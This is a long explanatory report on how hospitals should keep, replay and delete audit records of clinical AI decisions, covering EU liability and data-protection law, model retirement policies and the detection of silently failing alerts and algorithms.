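If a family sues the sepsis vendor and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must, at the family's request, order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form. Without that requirement, the family might receive several gigabytes of raw logs.

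If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. The vendor can rebut both presumptions, but will struggle to do so without records.

The directive does not settle whether a vendor that lawfully deleted its logs after six months has failed to disclose evidence. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the vendor may no longer have any. If deletion doesn't count as a failure to disclose, a short retention period would protect vendors from the presumption. The family could instead rely on another rule, under which a court presumes a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But they would first have to show that the defect or causal link was likely, and the deleted logs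 might have been their best evidence.

The disclosure duty also binds only the parties to the case. A family that sues the vendor alone can't use it to obtain the hospital's records, which may include the late lactate and the committee's reasons for version 7. The family would have to request those records under national court rules or data-protection law.

**Transposition.** Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. As of June 2026, only Hungary had done so, according to the law firm Jones Day. Ten others had published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. If a state is late, its patients generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until national law contains it.

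The Swedish and Finnish drafts also differ, even though states are supposed to apply the same rules. Sweden's would require claimants to seek disclosure before relying on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. Finland's draft has no such requirement, though a prior request may strengthen the claim. A Swedish patient may therefore depend more than a Finnish one on whether the vendor kept its logs.

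An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. They also cannot sue more than 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury emerged too slowly for them to sue within 10.

The time left for claims therefore shrinks as a product ages. If software goes on the market in 2028, claims for slow-emerging injuries end in 2053. A patient it assesses in 2028 has 25 years to claim, but a patient it assesses in 2037 has only 16. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product, so working out the deadline requires knowing which version made the decision and when that version was released.

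### A newborn screened by AI

A hypothetical device reads ultrasound scans of babies' hips for dysplasia, a condition in which the hip socket is too shallow. Treatment in the first months is usually simple. Without it, some children limp when they start to walk, while others notice nothing until they develop early arthritis as young adults.

The device goes on the EU market on September 1, 2028, and the manufacturer sells the last copy five years later. A girl is born in Germany on March 1, 2030. The device labels her scan normal that day, and her hospital treatment then ends.

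| Date | Her age | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2030 | 6 months | AI Act minimum for the logs |
| September 1, 2038 | 8 | AI Act minimum for the developer's documents; ordinary product claims |
| March 1, 2040 | 10 | German minimum for the patient's file |
| September 1, 2043 | 13 | EU minimum for the device file |
| September 1, 2053 | 23 | Product claims for slow-emerging injury |
| March 1, 2060 | 30 | Outer limit in German law for claiming against the hospital over bodily injury |

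In the spring of 2052, at 22, she sees a doctor about hip pain and learns that she has arthritis caused by dysplasia. If a court accepts this as a slow-emerging injury, she has until September 2053 to sue the manufacturer. The three-year period would otherwise run until 2055, but the outer limit ends it early. She has longer to sue the hospital, though German law's ordinary three-year period will also start once she knows enough to bring a claim.

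She needs the scan, the device's output, the version that produced it, and evidence of whether a doctor looked at the scan or relied on the label. If the hospital and the manufacturer kept everything for only the minimum period, they discarded the logs when she was a baby, the scan when she was 10, and the manufacturer's design documents when she was 13. She can still sue both, but with very little evidence about what happened.

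An English hospital following the NHS Code would keep her health record until March 2055, when she turns 25. That would cover her diagnosis at 22, provided the hospital had treated the AI's output as part of the record. A negligence claim in England normally has to start within three years of the patient learning of the injury and its likely cause, so the record would last until about her deadline for suing. But someone diagnosed at 28 could still sue after the record was gone.

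### Whether the record should last as long as the claim

The argument for long retention has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm from a decision can surface many years later.
2. The injured person may still be able to sue at that point.
3. Nobody can judge the decision fairly without its record.
4. So whoever holds the record should keep it for as long as someone could sue.

Harm can surface decades later, as with the hip scan, but many clinical decisions cause harm much sooner. A missed sepsis alert causes harm within hours or days. The family may still take years to discover that software was involved, and the three-year period for a product claim doesn't start until they know or should know about the defect. This makes a clearer case for keeping a sepsis model's records for around 10 years than for 25.

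The right to sue can expire before the harm surfaces, depending on the country, the defendant and the patient. The German girl loses her claim against the manufacturer at 23 but could have one against the hospital until 30. In England, a patient who lacks the mental capacity to conduct a case may face no deadline. A hospital that applied the conclusion literally would therefore have to keep some patients' records for life, and it can't always tell in advance which patients' records to keep that long.

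The premise about fair judgment is the most contestable, because other evidence can show that a product was defective. If tests on thousands of scans show that one version missed a third of shallow sockets, a court can find a defect without this girl's record. But it still needs evidence about her case to decide whether the defect harmed her, because a doctor may have read the scan independently, or the scan may never have reached the device.

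The value of the record also depends on the inputs. The hip device reads one fixed image, so an expert who has the image and the right version of the software may be able to reproduce the label without any log. The sepsis model reads data that arrive late and that staff later correct, so the patient's chart can't replace a record of the model's decisions.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the drawbacks of keeping the record. Storage is a minor one, since 25 years of the sepsis hospital's full records would take up just under 9 terabytes. Privacy matters more, because data-protection law limits how long a hospital may hold identifiable data without a good reason.

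Still, deletion harms the patient most, who usually has to prove the case and had no say in the retention period. The hospital and the vendor may even benefit when an embarrassing record disappears, which is a good reason not to let them choose the shortest lawful period by default. But deletion can also hurt them, because the same record might have shown that the device flagged the hip correctly and that the parents missed the follow-up appointment.

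A hospital would do better to set the retention period by type of decision. Where harm may emerge slowly, as in screening or the treatment of children, it should keep the record until the final deadline for legal claims, or for a long fixed period if there is no deadline. For most other decisions, the national retention period for medical records is a sensible minimum, which the hospital should extend where ordinary claims can outlast it. Six months is too short for either group.

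After a few years, the hospital could keep only a summary with the score, the versions and the action, but this might leave out evidence needed in a later dispute. In the sepsis case, a summary with 0.57, version 7 and "no alert" would settle a dispute about the threshold, but not one about the lactate unless somebody had thought to include the missing result. The hospital would be choosing what to delete before knowing what the dispute was about, and it might later be the defendant.

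Summaries would also save little storage for the sepsis model. Cutting each record to half a kilobyte would reduce the yearly total from about 350 gigabytes to 9, which hardly justifies the lost information. The case for summaries is stronger for large images and long language-model prompts, especially prompts full of personal details that had no bearing on the decision. If a hospital summarizes such records, it should keep the list of missing inputs, the model and policy versions, what the clinician saw and did, and a hash of each deleted file. If the girl's parents had kept a copy of her original scan file, the hash could confirm that the device had read that file.

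## Keeping decisions replayable and deleting what should go

A hospital could keep the record of the 03:12 decision for ten years and still be unable to replay the decision, because the record lists sepsis model 2.4 and policy version 7 but doesn't contain the model or the policy. If the vendor's updates have overwritten the model by then, a reviewer can see that the score was 0.57 but can't check it or find out what it would have been with the lactate result.

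Replay depends on at least six things outside the log, and routine maintenance can destroy any of them.

| What must survive | What it does in the sepsis case | How a hospital loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Turn the inputs into a score | The vendor's update overwrites the old file |
| Policy file | Holds the 0.60 threshold and the mute rule | Someone types the next threshold over the old one on a settings screen |
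| Preprocessing code and its constants | Fill in the missing lactate | The software recalculates the hospital median every January and keeps only the latest value |
| Software environment | Runs the model | A library the model needs disappears, or the new server can't run it |
| Code tables | Link each code to a laboratory test or drug | The pharmacy gives a retired code to a different drug |
| Keys | Check signatures and decrypt records | The employee who managed them leaves, or the hospital replaces the device that stored them |

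Losing keys can do the most harm. If the key that checks signatures is lost, a reviewer can still read the record but can't confirm who signed it, and nobody can read the record without the decryption key.

Software can stop working even while people are looking after it. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed and runs in its own radiology practice. Although the live system is monitored daily, they give a missing software package as an example of a technical failure. They also formally retired a prostate model after changes to the technical architecture stopped images from reaching it, since another model could do the job. That was sensible, but people are most likely to delete a model's weights when they retire it, so the retirement procedure should start by archiving them.

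Keeping decisions replayable takes little storage when a hospital runs the models itself. For example, 17 models of 500 megabytes each would take up 8.5 gigabytes. The hospital can save each model with its preprocessing code and libraries in a container, a package that runs in much the same way on different computers. Every year, it should replay a few old decisions from the container on a machine that has never run the model. Otherwise it may not discover a missing file until a court asks for a replay.

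### Hosted models last one or two years

A hospital can't archive a hosted model, because the provider keeps the weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, and most current models are guaranteed to stay available for about a year after launch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Anthropic gave notice of its retirement on September 30, 2026, and requests to the model have failed since November 30.

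OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants and image models, but previews may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's schedule seems to fall short of this policy, because the company gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice on October 14, 2026.

Many hospitals buy these models through a cloud company, which sets its own retirement dates. Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the terms for models added to its Bedrock service on or after September 7, 2026. Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, then permanently deactivates the old model.

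| Company | Minimum notice | How long a model lasts | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | At least about a year for most current models | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks | No stated minimum | Requests fail; dedicated capacity is possible in some cases |
| Microsoft | 60 days (30 for previews) | 18 months, less for some models | Requests fail, or go to a replacement model |
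| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Set for each model | Requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer |
| Google Cloud | No stated minimum | 12 to 16 months for Gemini 1.0 to 2.0 | Requests fail |

Shutdown dates can also change. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, which covers its separate service for developers, lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises "advance notice" without specifying a minimum period. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced that one image model's shutdown had been postponed by more than five months.

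One seller can retire a model months before another does. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, while OpenAI plans to keep it running until January 14, 2027. The audit record should therefore name the seller as well as the model.

A retirement can also change the model without anyone at the hospital noticing. When Microsoft retired that version of GPT-4o, it automatically moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1. A hospital can turn this off, but its tool will then stop working on the retirement date. Google Cloud offers aliases, model names that always point to the latest stable version. An audit record that contains only the model name the hospital's software requested may not identify the model that produced the output.

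Outside experts lose access sooner than the hospital does. Google Cloud blocks new access a month before a model is retired, Microsoft stops accepting new customers 12 months after a model's launch, and AWS does so as soon as the notice period starts. An expert hired by a patient's family would probably be a new customer. AWS may also cut off existing customers after 15 days of inactivity during the notice period. A hospital that had switched to a newer model and kept the old one only for investigations could lose access this way. Sending the old model a few test requests every week would prevent this.

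Even while a model is still available, its provider may stop accepting requests that it used to accept. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, so a request logged with "temperature 0" now returns an error in that version. OpenAI scheduled a feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers to shut down on November 30, 2026. A hospital that had logged only a stored prompt's identifier could have lost the text that its model received.

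### Preserved weights and who can use them

Removing a model from public service doesn't necessarily destroy it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the company's first steps better than anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI's model retirement policy includes no such promise.

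However, Anthropic has not promised outsiders access to the preserved weights. Its reasons for keeping them concern safety, research, users who value a particular model and the possible welfare of the models, not audits. It kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users and, on request, through its API. But in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic declined to commit to doing the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

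None of the five companies' retirement policies gives a court or a hospital the right to have a retired model run on an old request. A court might order the provider to run it, but the family in a dispute would probably be suing the hospital or the software vendor, and neither has the model's weights. A provider willing to run the model would also need the original serving software, settings and filters.

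Suppose a German hospital uses Claude Fable 5.2 to draft a discharge summary in December 2026. Anthropic guarantees the model until November 9, 2027, but the hospital must keep the patient's file for ten years after treatment, so the file could outlast the model by nine years. The gap can be longer. A hosted model with an 18-month life would have been gone for about two decades by the time the girl with the missed hip dysplasia was diagnosed at 22.

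With a saved output, the hospital can replay its own policy, but it can't test how the model would have responded to a different input. If a hosted model labeled a nurse's note "routine" and was then retired, nobody could test whether one more sentence about the patient's breathing would have changed the label. The hospital can reduce this loss by running what-if tests on every decision under complaint or investigation during the 60-day notice period before retirement, and saving the answers. For decisions that someone may need to replay many years later, it is safer to use a model whose weights the hospital can store and run itself.

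### Images take up nearly all the storage

The Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week, or about 520,000 times a year. If each run produced a full audit record of 20 kilobytes, a year of records would fit on a memory stick, though copies of the scans would take up much more space.

| What the hospital keeps for each run | Assumed size | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
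| Location and hash of the scan | 250 bytes | 130 MB | 1.3 GB |
| Full audit record | 20 KB | 10 GB | 104 GB |
| One CT slice, 512 × 512 pixels at 2 bytes each | 0.5 MB | 270 GB | 2.7 TB |
| Copy of the whole scan | 250 MB | 130 TB | 1,300 TB |

Most of the 130 terabytes would duplicate scans already in the hospital's image archive. The audit trail could instead store each scan's location and hash. At the Mayo Clinic, the software that starts each algorithm already passes it the images' locations, so that software could also log them. A reviewer would then fetch the scan, recalculate its hash and compare it with the stored one.

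This works only while the archive keeps the scan unchanged. An archive may delete scans on its own schedule, for example eight years after an adult's care ends. It may also compress old scans to save space, or update the patient's name in the file after a marriage. Compressing or editing the file changes its hash, and nobody can tell from the mismatch alone whether the change corrected a surname or blurred a tumor.

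Separate hashes for the image and the patient details solve the surname problem. If the software calculates the image hash from the pixel values, lossless compression won't change the hash, because it preserves every pixel. Lossy compression alters pixels, so replaying the decision then requires a copy of the original. Before removing a scan, the archive's deletion software should also check whether an audit record still depends on it.

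For a model that reads a single slice, the hospital could save the slice exactly as the model received it, after cropping and resizing. This would take a five-hundredth of the storage, and the hospital could rerun the model without the preprocessing code. But a reviewer would still need the original scan to find out if that code had cropped out the tumor.

### Why a hospital should not keep only the failures

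When copies are necessary but too large to keep for every patient, a hospital can keep them all for a short time and then delete some. For example, it might keep every scan copy for a year, and after that only the copies for high-stakes decisions and a random sample of the rest. It would keep the compact audit records for their full retention period.

Solozobov's tiers set the level of detail when the decision is made. Waiting a year before setting it lets the hospital take account of overrides, complaints and bad outcomes. However, the wait has to be long enough for the harm to appear. A year is enough to discover most missed cases of sepsis but too short for problems missed on a baby's hip scan, so a hospital should treat all newborn screening as high-stakes whatever the result.

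Failed cases alone are not enough to compare failure rates. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 scans from two scanners and keeps only the failures, 600 from scanner A and 400 from scanner B. Scanner A looks worse, but it may simply have produced more scans, and the hospital can't check this from its archive because it threw away the successful ones.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the archive | 600 | 400 |
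| Failure rate if A made 60,000 scans and B made 40,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate if A made 90,000 scans and B made 10,000 | 0.7% | 4% |

The same archive could come from two equally good scanners or from a pair in which scanner B fails six times as often. A count of each scanner's scans would show which is true, and counts take up almost no space. But the cause may be something nobody thought to count, such as slice thickness or the angle of the patient's arm. A random sample of all the scans allows a comparison on any feature the scans contain.

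A 1% sample of 520,000 runs contains 5,200 scans and takes up 1.3 terabytes a year. If 2% of those scans had some fault, the hospital could estimate the overall fault rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. But a single sampling rate would not suit the Mayo Clinic, where an algorithm that measures body composition runs 8,158 times a week and one for images of the carotid arteries runs four times. A 1% sample would include only about two carotid scans a year, and keeping all 208 would need only 52 gigabytes.

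When sampling rates differ, each record must include the rate at which it was sampled. A scan kept at 1% stands for 100 scans, and one kept at 10% stands for ten. Without this weighting, rare cases kept at higher rates would look far more common than they were. Software should choose the sample, because staff might avoid keeping scans that embarrass them.

The draft international standard on AI logging also leans toward deletion. According to VDE, it reserves long-term storage for logs that the law or a regulator requires. A hospital that followed this literally might delete its random sample, since no law clearly requires one.

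### The privacy case against keeping everything

The hospital also has to justify what it keeps. Under the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may hold identifiable data only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR allows longer storage, with safeguards, for research, statistics and public-interest archiving. This exception may cover a well-protected random sample.

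Article 17 of the GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, but there are important exceptions for hospitals. These include data that the law requires the hospital to keep, data needed for certain public-health and health-care purposes, and data needed to bring or defend a legal claim. If the hospital counts the 03:12 score as part of the patient's medical record, it can usually refuse a request to erase the score while the retention period for that record is running.

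Each exception covers only what is necessary, so a hospital can't use the last one to keep everything on the grounds that any patient might sue one day. For a claim about the missed alert, it would need its records of the score, the missing lactate and the policy version, but probably not a language-model prompt that happened to include the patient's account of her divorce. Storage limitation still applies to data kept under an exception, so the hospital also has to set an end date.

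Keeping logs longer also raises the risk of a breach. If a hospital had a 1% chance each year of having its decision logs stolen, the chance would be about 10% over ten years and 22% over 25. A later theft would expose more patients. Some of the stolen data might be unknown even to them, since a model may have scored them for dementia or alcohol misuse without anyone telling them.

Staff have reasons to object too. A good audit record shows that a named nurse closed an alert after four seconds. Ten years of such entries amount to a detailed file on how she works, which a manager could use in a dispute unrelated to patient safety. Nurses who expect this may leave alerts open longer without reading them, which would make the records less accurate. The hospital can store job roles in the main record and names in a separate table that only investigators can open. It could delete most names earlier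 than the clinical data, though it should keep them for any case under investigation.

This justifies removing any details from the 03:12 record that no reviewer would need, but not deleting the whole record after six months. It also requires a way to delete the remaining details on time.

### Deleting from a log that nobody can change

Protections against tampering interfere with deletion. Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, and write-once storage doesn't allow removal at all.

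Pseudonymization is the mildest remedy. The hospital replaces the patient's name and number with a random code and stores the table linking codes to patients separately. Someone who steals only the log will find it harder to identify anyone, but the hospital can still link every code to a patient, so the data remain personal for the hospital.

The software can also encrypt each decision's content with a separate key, so that the hospital erases the content by destroying the key. This works even on backups and write-once disks, where the hospital can't delete the data themselves. It can erase one decision without affecting the others, and 520,000 keys of 32 bytes take up only about 17 megabytes. However, the hospital has to destroy every copy of the key, and the content stays erased only as long as nobody can break the encryption. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that European regulators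 have warned that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually become breakable if the data stay in place indefinitely.

Another approach keeps the content out of the permanent log altogether. The hospital stores the content *m* in an ordinary database with a long random number *r*, called a salt. Only a hash of the two goes into the log:

c = H(r, m)

The chain then links these hashes instead of the records. When the retention period ends, the hospital deletes *m* and *r* from the database. The chain still matches because *c* hasn't changed, and a reviewer can see that an entry existed but can't read it. The hospital should add a new entry recording who deleted the content, when and under which rule, so that nobody mistakes a lawful deletion for a cover-up.

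### Whether a hash is personal data

The permanent hash solves the problem only if the law allows the hospital to keep it, which depends on whether anyone could use the hash to learn about a patient.

Without a salt, short records are easy to recover from their hashes. Suppose the log contains a hash of the patient's number, the time and the score. A thief who knows the patient's number and the time can hash all 101 possible scores from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. If the thief knows the time but not the patient's ten-digit number, there are still only about a trillion combinations, and a graphics card can test billions of hashes a second. A scan is too complex to guess, but anyone with a copy can calculate its hash and confirm that the patient was in the log. A secret 256-bit salt prevents both attacks, because the thief would also have to guess the salt.

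The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, addressed this in the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). According to PPC Land, the Board describes putting only a salted hash, or one made with a secret key, on the chain, with the original data and the salt or key stored confidentially elsewhere. It considers a hash with neither a salt nor a key generally insufficient. The law firm Slaughter and May summarizes the advice as keeping personal data off the chain wherever possible and storing only hashes or proofs on it.

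A hospital's internal log isn't a typical blockchain, but the hospital would be unwise to assume that the log is exempt from the EDPB's guidelines. Part of the guidelines doesn't cover chains that a single organization runs for itself, though the EDPB still expects the organization to assess whether it needs a blockchain. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the advice to minimize personal data also applies to private chains.

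Whether a hash is personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymized data aren't automatically personal data for everyone who receives them (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). The EDPB adopted this approach in draft guidelines on anonymization in July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the test is who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them. The hospital's hourly fingerprints would therefore probably not be personal data for an outside witness that holds nothing else, but they would be for the hospital, which has the salts and the records.

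Some details of the approach aren't settled law. The guidelines on anonymization are still a draft, and Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* notes that the EDPB opposed a proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

Once the hospital has destroyed both the record and the salt, nobody can test a guess against the hash, so there is a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data, even for the hospital. In its description of the 2025 draft of the blockchain guidelines, National Law Review lists a similar technique as a way to obscure data after the originals are gone. The argument fails if the permanent entry also contains the patient's number, or a ward and an exact time that would identify the patient, so those details belong in the erasable database.

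But destroying the salt also destroys evidence. If the parents of the girl with hip dysplasia had kept her scan, the hospital would need the salt to prove that the device had read that same file. A hospital can therefore delete the scan when storage or privacy requires it, keep the salt under strict access control until the last deadline for a claim, and then destroy the salt.

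## Detecting a component that has stopped working

Suppose the laboratory feed at the invented hospital fails completely. The sepsis software finds no lactate results, so it fills in the hospital median for every patient and keeps producing 48,000 scores a day. The only sign on the wards is that somewhat fewer alerts arrive, which could just mean that fewer patients have sepsis that week.

This is a component failure, because one part of the chain no longer does what its builders intended. In drift, every part still works as built, but the patients or the hospital's practices have changed and the model has become less accurate. If the hospital mistook the dead feed for drift and retrained the model on that month's data, the new model would learn to give lactate no weight, and would continue to do so after engineers had repaired the feed.

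Component failures often go unnoticed because when an alert doesn't fire, it looks as if the patient didn't need one. The failure becomes visible only when someone counts alerts across many patients.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Much of the evidence comes from simple rule-based alerts. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved an alert for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

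In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have fired for them in their first year even if it had been working. The failure therefore had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. In February 2013, one of the researchers happened to use this alert in a demonstration, and it didn't appear.

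The team then graphed the history of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed to fire for more than two years. Somebody had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the software treated both as false for every child. By the time the researchers found this, someone had removed the conditions, again without documenting it.

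| Fault | Estimated effect | Duration | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code for amiodarone | 9,774 missed thyroid reminders | 39 months | A chance demonstration |
| Stray conditions in the lead rule | 176,708 missed reminders | 850 days | Graphs of past alerts |
| Faulty software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts of many kinds | A few days | Users complained at once |
| Failed drug classification service | 69,592 extra reminders about drugs such as aspirin | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

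The estimates compare the actual number of alerts with the number a statistical model predicted. They count alerts, not patients, and one patient can set off the same alert many times. Still, the durations differ strikingly. After the upgrade, doctors saw an alert suggesting they consider a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, and people report errors like that.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a later study of more hospitals by Wright, Ai and colleagues, classified 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. In 33 of them an alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Users had reported 37 of the 68. Since users mostly notice unwanted alerts, silent failures are probably more common than these figures suggest.

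Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for unreported failures in five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses Epic's EHR. They confirmed four of 21 suspicious patterns as malfunctions, none of which the hospital's analysts or users had noticed. A reminder to measure the height of cancer patients had stopped because the hospital had discontinued the department it was tied to in the EHR. A flu-vaccine reminder did not appear for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.

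Recent studies suggest that hospitals still depend heavily on complaints to detect malfunctioning alerts. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that interrupted clinicians 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, and the hospital removed it within ten days. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single kidney-disease alert, even though researchers were monitoring it for a clinical trial. The researchers traced the causes mainly through feedback from clinicians and reviews of patients' charts.

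### Three failures at the Mayo Clinic

Less evidence has been published on AI models. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after its development. Few of these monitored a system in live use, and radiology was overrepresented. The most useful study for component failures is the Mayo Clinic's account of its 17 radiology algorithms.

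At the Mayo Clinic, routing software uses each scan's labels, such as a short description of the scan type, to select the algorithm that should process it. Before 2024, radiologists often had to tell the AI team that results were missing, which delayed their reports. The team then introduced regular monitoring, including a weekly email that lists how many times each algorithm ran. Cook and colleagues describe two algorithms whose counts fell to zero.

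One algorithm maps nerve pathways in the brain from MRI scans and normally runs about 29 times a week. The team found that no scans with the expected description were reaching it. The MRI technologists were still doing the scans, but the description had changed, so the routing software no longer recognized them. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team updated the routing rules.

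The other was the prostate model that the Mayo Clinic later retired, which averaged 32 runs a week. Its scans still had the right description, but the infrastructure change stopped them from reaching the model.

A third model failed only on some scans, which made the problem harder to diagnose. It outlines the carotid arteries and the ring of arteries at the base of the brain, and specialists use the outlines to make 3D images. The specialists reported failures one at a time, and each case looked unique. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, so the average alone would have given little cause for concern.

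The team found the pattern when it pooled the cases for its annual review. Many of the failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, but the model could process some scans from those machines. Further analysis showed that the failures occurred with large images and thin slices, which the new scanners often produce. If the team had attributed the failures to the scanner type, it might have blocked scans that the model could process.

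The specialists' median turnaround time was 19 minutes when the model produced an outline and 44 minutes when they had to start from scratch because it didn't. The missing outline may not account for the whole difference, because the scans that failed were often larger and may have taken longer to outline anyway. The software also often ran for more than an hour on large images before failing, so waiting for it could take longer than doing the work by hand.

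The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimeters, and began developing a new model. The new rules were a sensible fix, but they make the failure rate a less useful measure, because an excluded scan can't count as a failure even though the specialist still gets no outline. The hospital should therefore count excluded scans too.

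### How many silent weeks are enough

An empty week could be a coincidence, especially for an algorithm that rarely runs. If runs follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant average rate, the chance of no runs in *n* weeks is

P(no runs) = e^(−λn)

where *λ* is the average number of runs per week. The Mayo Clinic's averages give these results:

| Algorithm | Average runs a week | One empty week | Two in a row | Three in a row |
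|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve pathways | 29 | 3 in 10 trillion | Negligible | Negligible |
| Carotid images | 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| Multi-energy CT processing | 3 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |

For the nerve-pathway algorithm, one empty week is conclusive evidence that something has changed. The CT algorithm should have an empty week by chance two or three times a year, so the team would need to see two or three in a row to draw the same conclusion.

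The Mayo Clinic has three algorithms that average only three or four runs a week. If the team investigated every time one of them went a week without running, it would have four or five false alarms a year. Waiting for two empty weeks in a row would reduce this to about one every six years, but a few more scans would go unprocessed each time an algorithm really had failed. A reasonable compromise would be to phone the scanner room after one empty week and start a full investigation after two.

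The calculation assumes that scans are independent and arrive at a constant rate. Scans aren't independent if one doctor orders all of them, and when that doctor takes two weeks off, two empty weeks are certain. The rate isn't constant if the clinic closes for a holiday or a scanner is out of service. The published averages may also include weeks when an algorithm was broken, in which case its normal rate is higher. Even a conclusive result only rules out chance, because a scanner that is out of service and a broken router both produce a count of zero.

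Standard control charts, which the Mayo Clinic also uses, can miss failures in rarely used algorithms. A common rule raises an alarm when a count falls more than three standard deviations below the average. For a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. With an average of 29, the limit is 29 − 3 × 5.4, or about 13, so a fault that stopped half the scans might not set off the alarm. When the average is below nine, the limit is below zero, and even a week with no scans can't set off the alarm. Another common rule looks for eight points in a row on one side of the average, which takes two months on a weekly chart.

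These charts also raise many false alarms. Kassakian and colleagues tested a set of such rules, which flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies that an expert had picked out by eye but also raised 44 alerts for what he had considered normal. The test compared the rules only with the expert's judgment, so it doesn't show how many real malfunctions the charts would catch.

Researchers have tried more elaborate methods. *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring* (Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, 2017) covers ways to detect when an alert's behavior changes. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compares six methods, and *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports that all six found the known malfunctions. A hospital probably gains more from starting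 to count than from choosing the best method, although a slow decline like the amiodarone alert's needs a test designed for gradual change.

No method that looks for a drop will catch an alert that never worked. In the study of 68 malfunctions, 37 were present from the day the hospital switched the alert on, so there was no normal period to compare them with. To find these, a hospital needs an expected count from another source. For the amiodarone alert, it could use pharmacy and laboratory data to count the patients who had taken the drug for a year without a thyroid test.

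### Whether anyone used the output

A normal run count shows that an algorithm is running, but not that its output reaches anyone or is any good. The Mayo Clinic team has four ways to estimate use, all unreliable.

| Measure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | Algorithms run automatically, including on scans for which nobody wants the output |
| Clicks to accept, rework or reject a result (four algorithms) | Radiologists can look at a result and use it without clicking |
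| Orders for the algorithm (two algorithms) | The choice of scan protocol determines whether it runs, with or without an order |
| Mentions in radiology reports | Radiologists often use a cleaned-up image without mentioning it |

Clicks are probably the most accurate of these measures, but one week they rose sharply for the body composition algorithm because a new user who wanted results from the kidney stone algorithm had been clicking on both. Besides distorting the count, such clicks can put information into the patient's record. The team responded by improving its training materials.

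A run can also finish normally and produce a useless result, such as an outline in the wrong place. The software records this as a success, so someone has to look at the image to discover the problem. For three algorithms, the team keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, so it can measure how much the specialists changed. An audit record that includes both the original output and the override provides the same evidence for other kinds of decision.

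### Finding the part that broke

A count of zero shows that something is wrong, but not where. To find the broken part, a hospital needs a count at each step of the chain. The three Mayo Clinic failures would look quite different in such a record:

| Step | Nerve pathways | Prostate | Arteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner produced suitable scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scans had the expected description | No | Yes | Yes |
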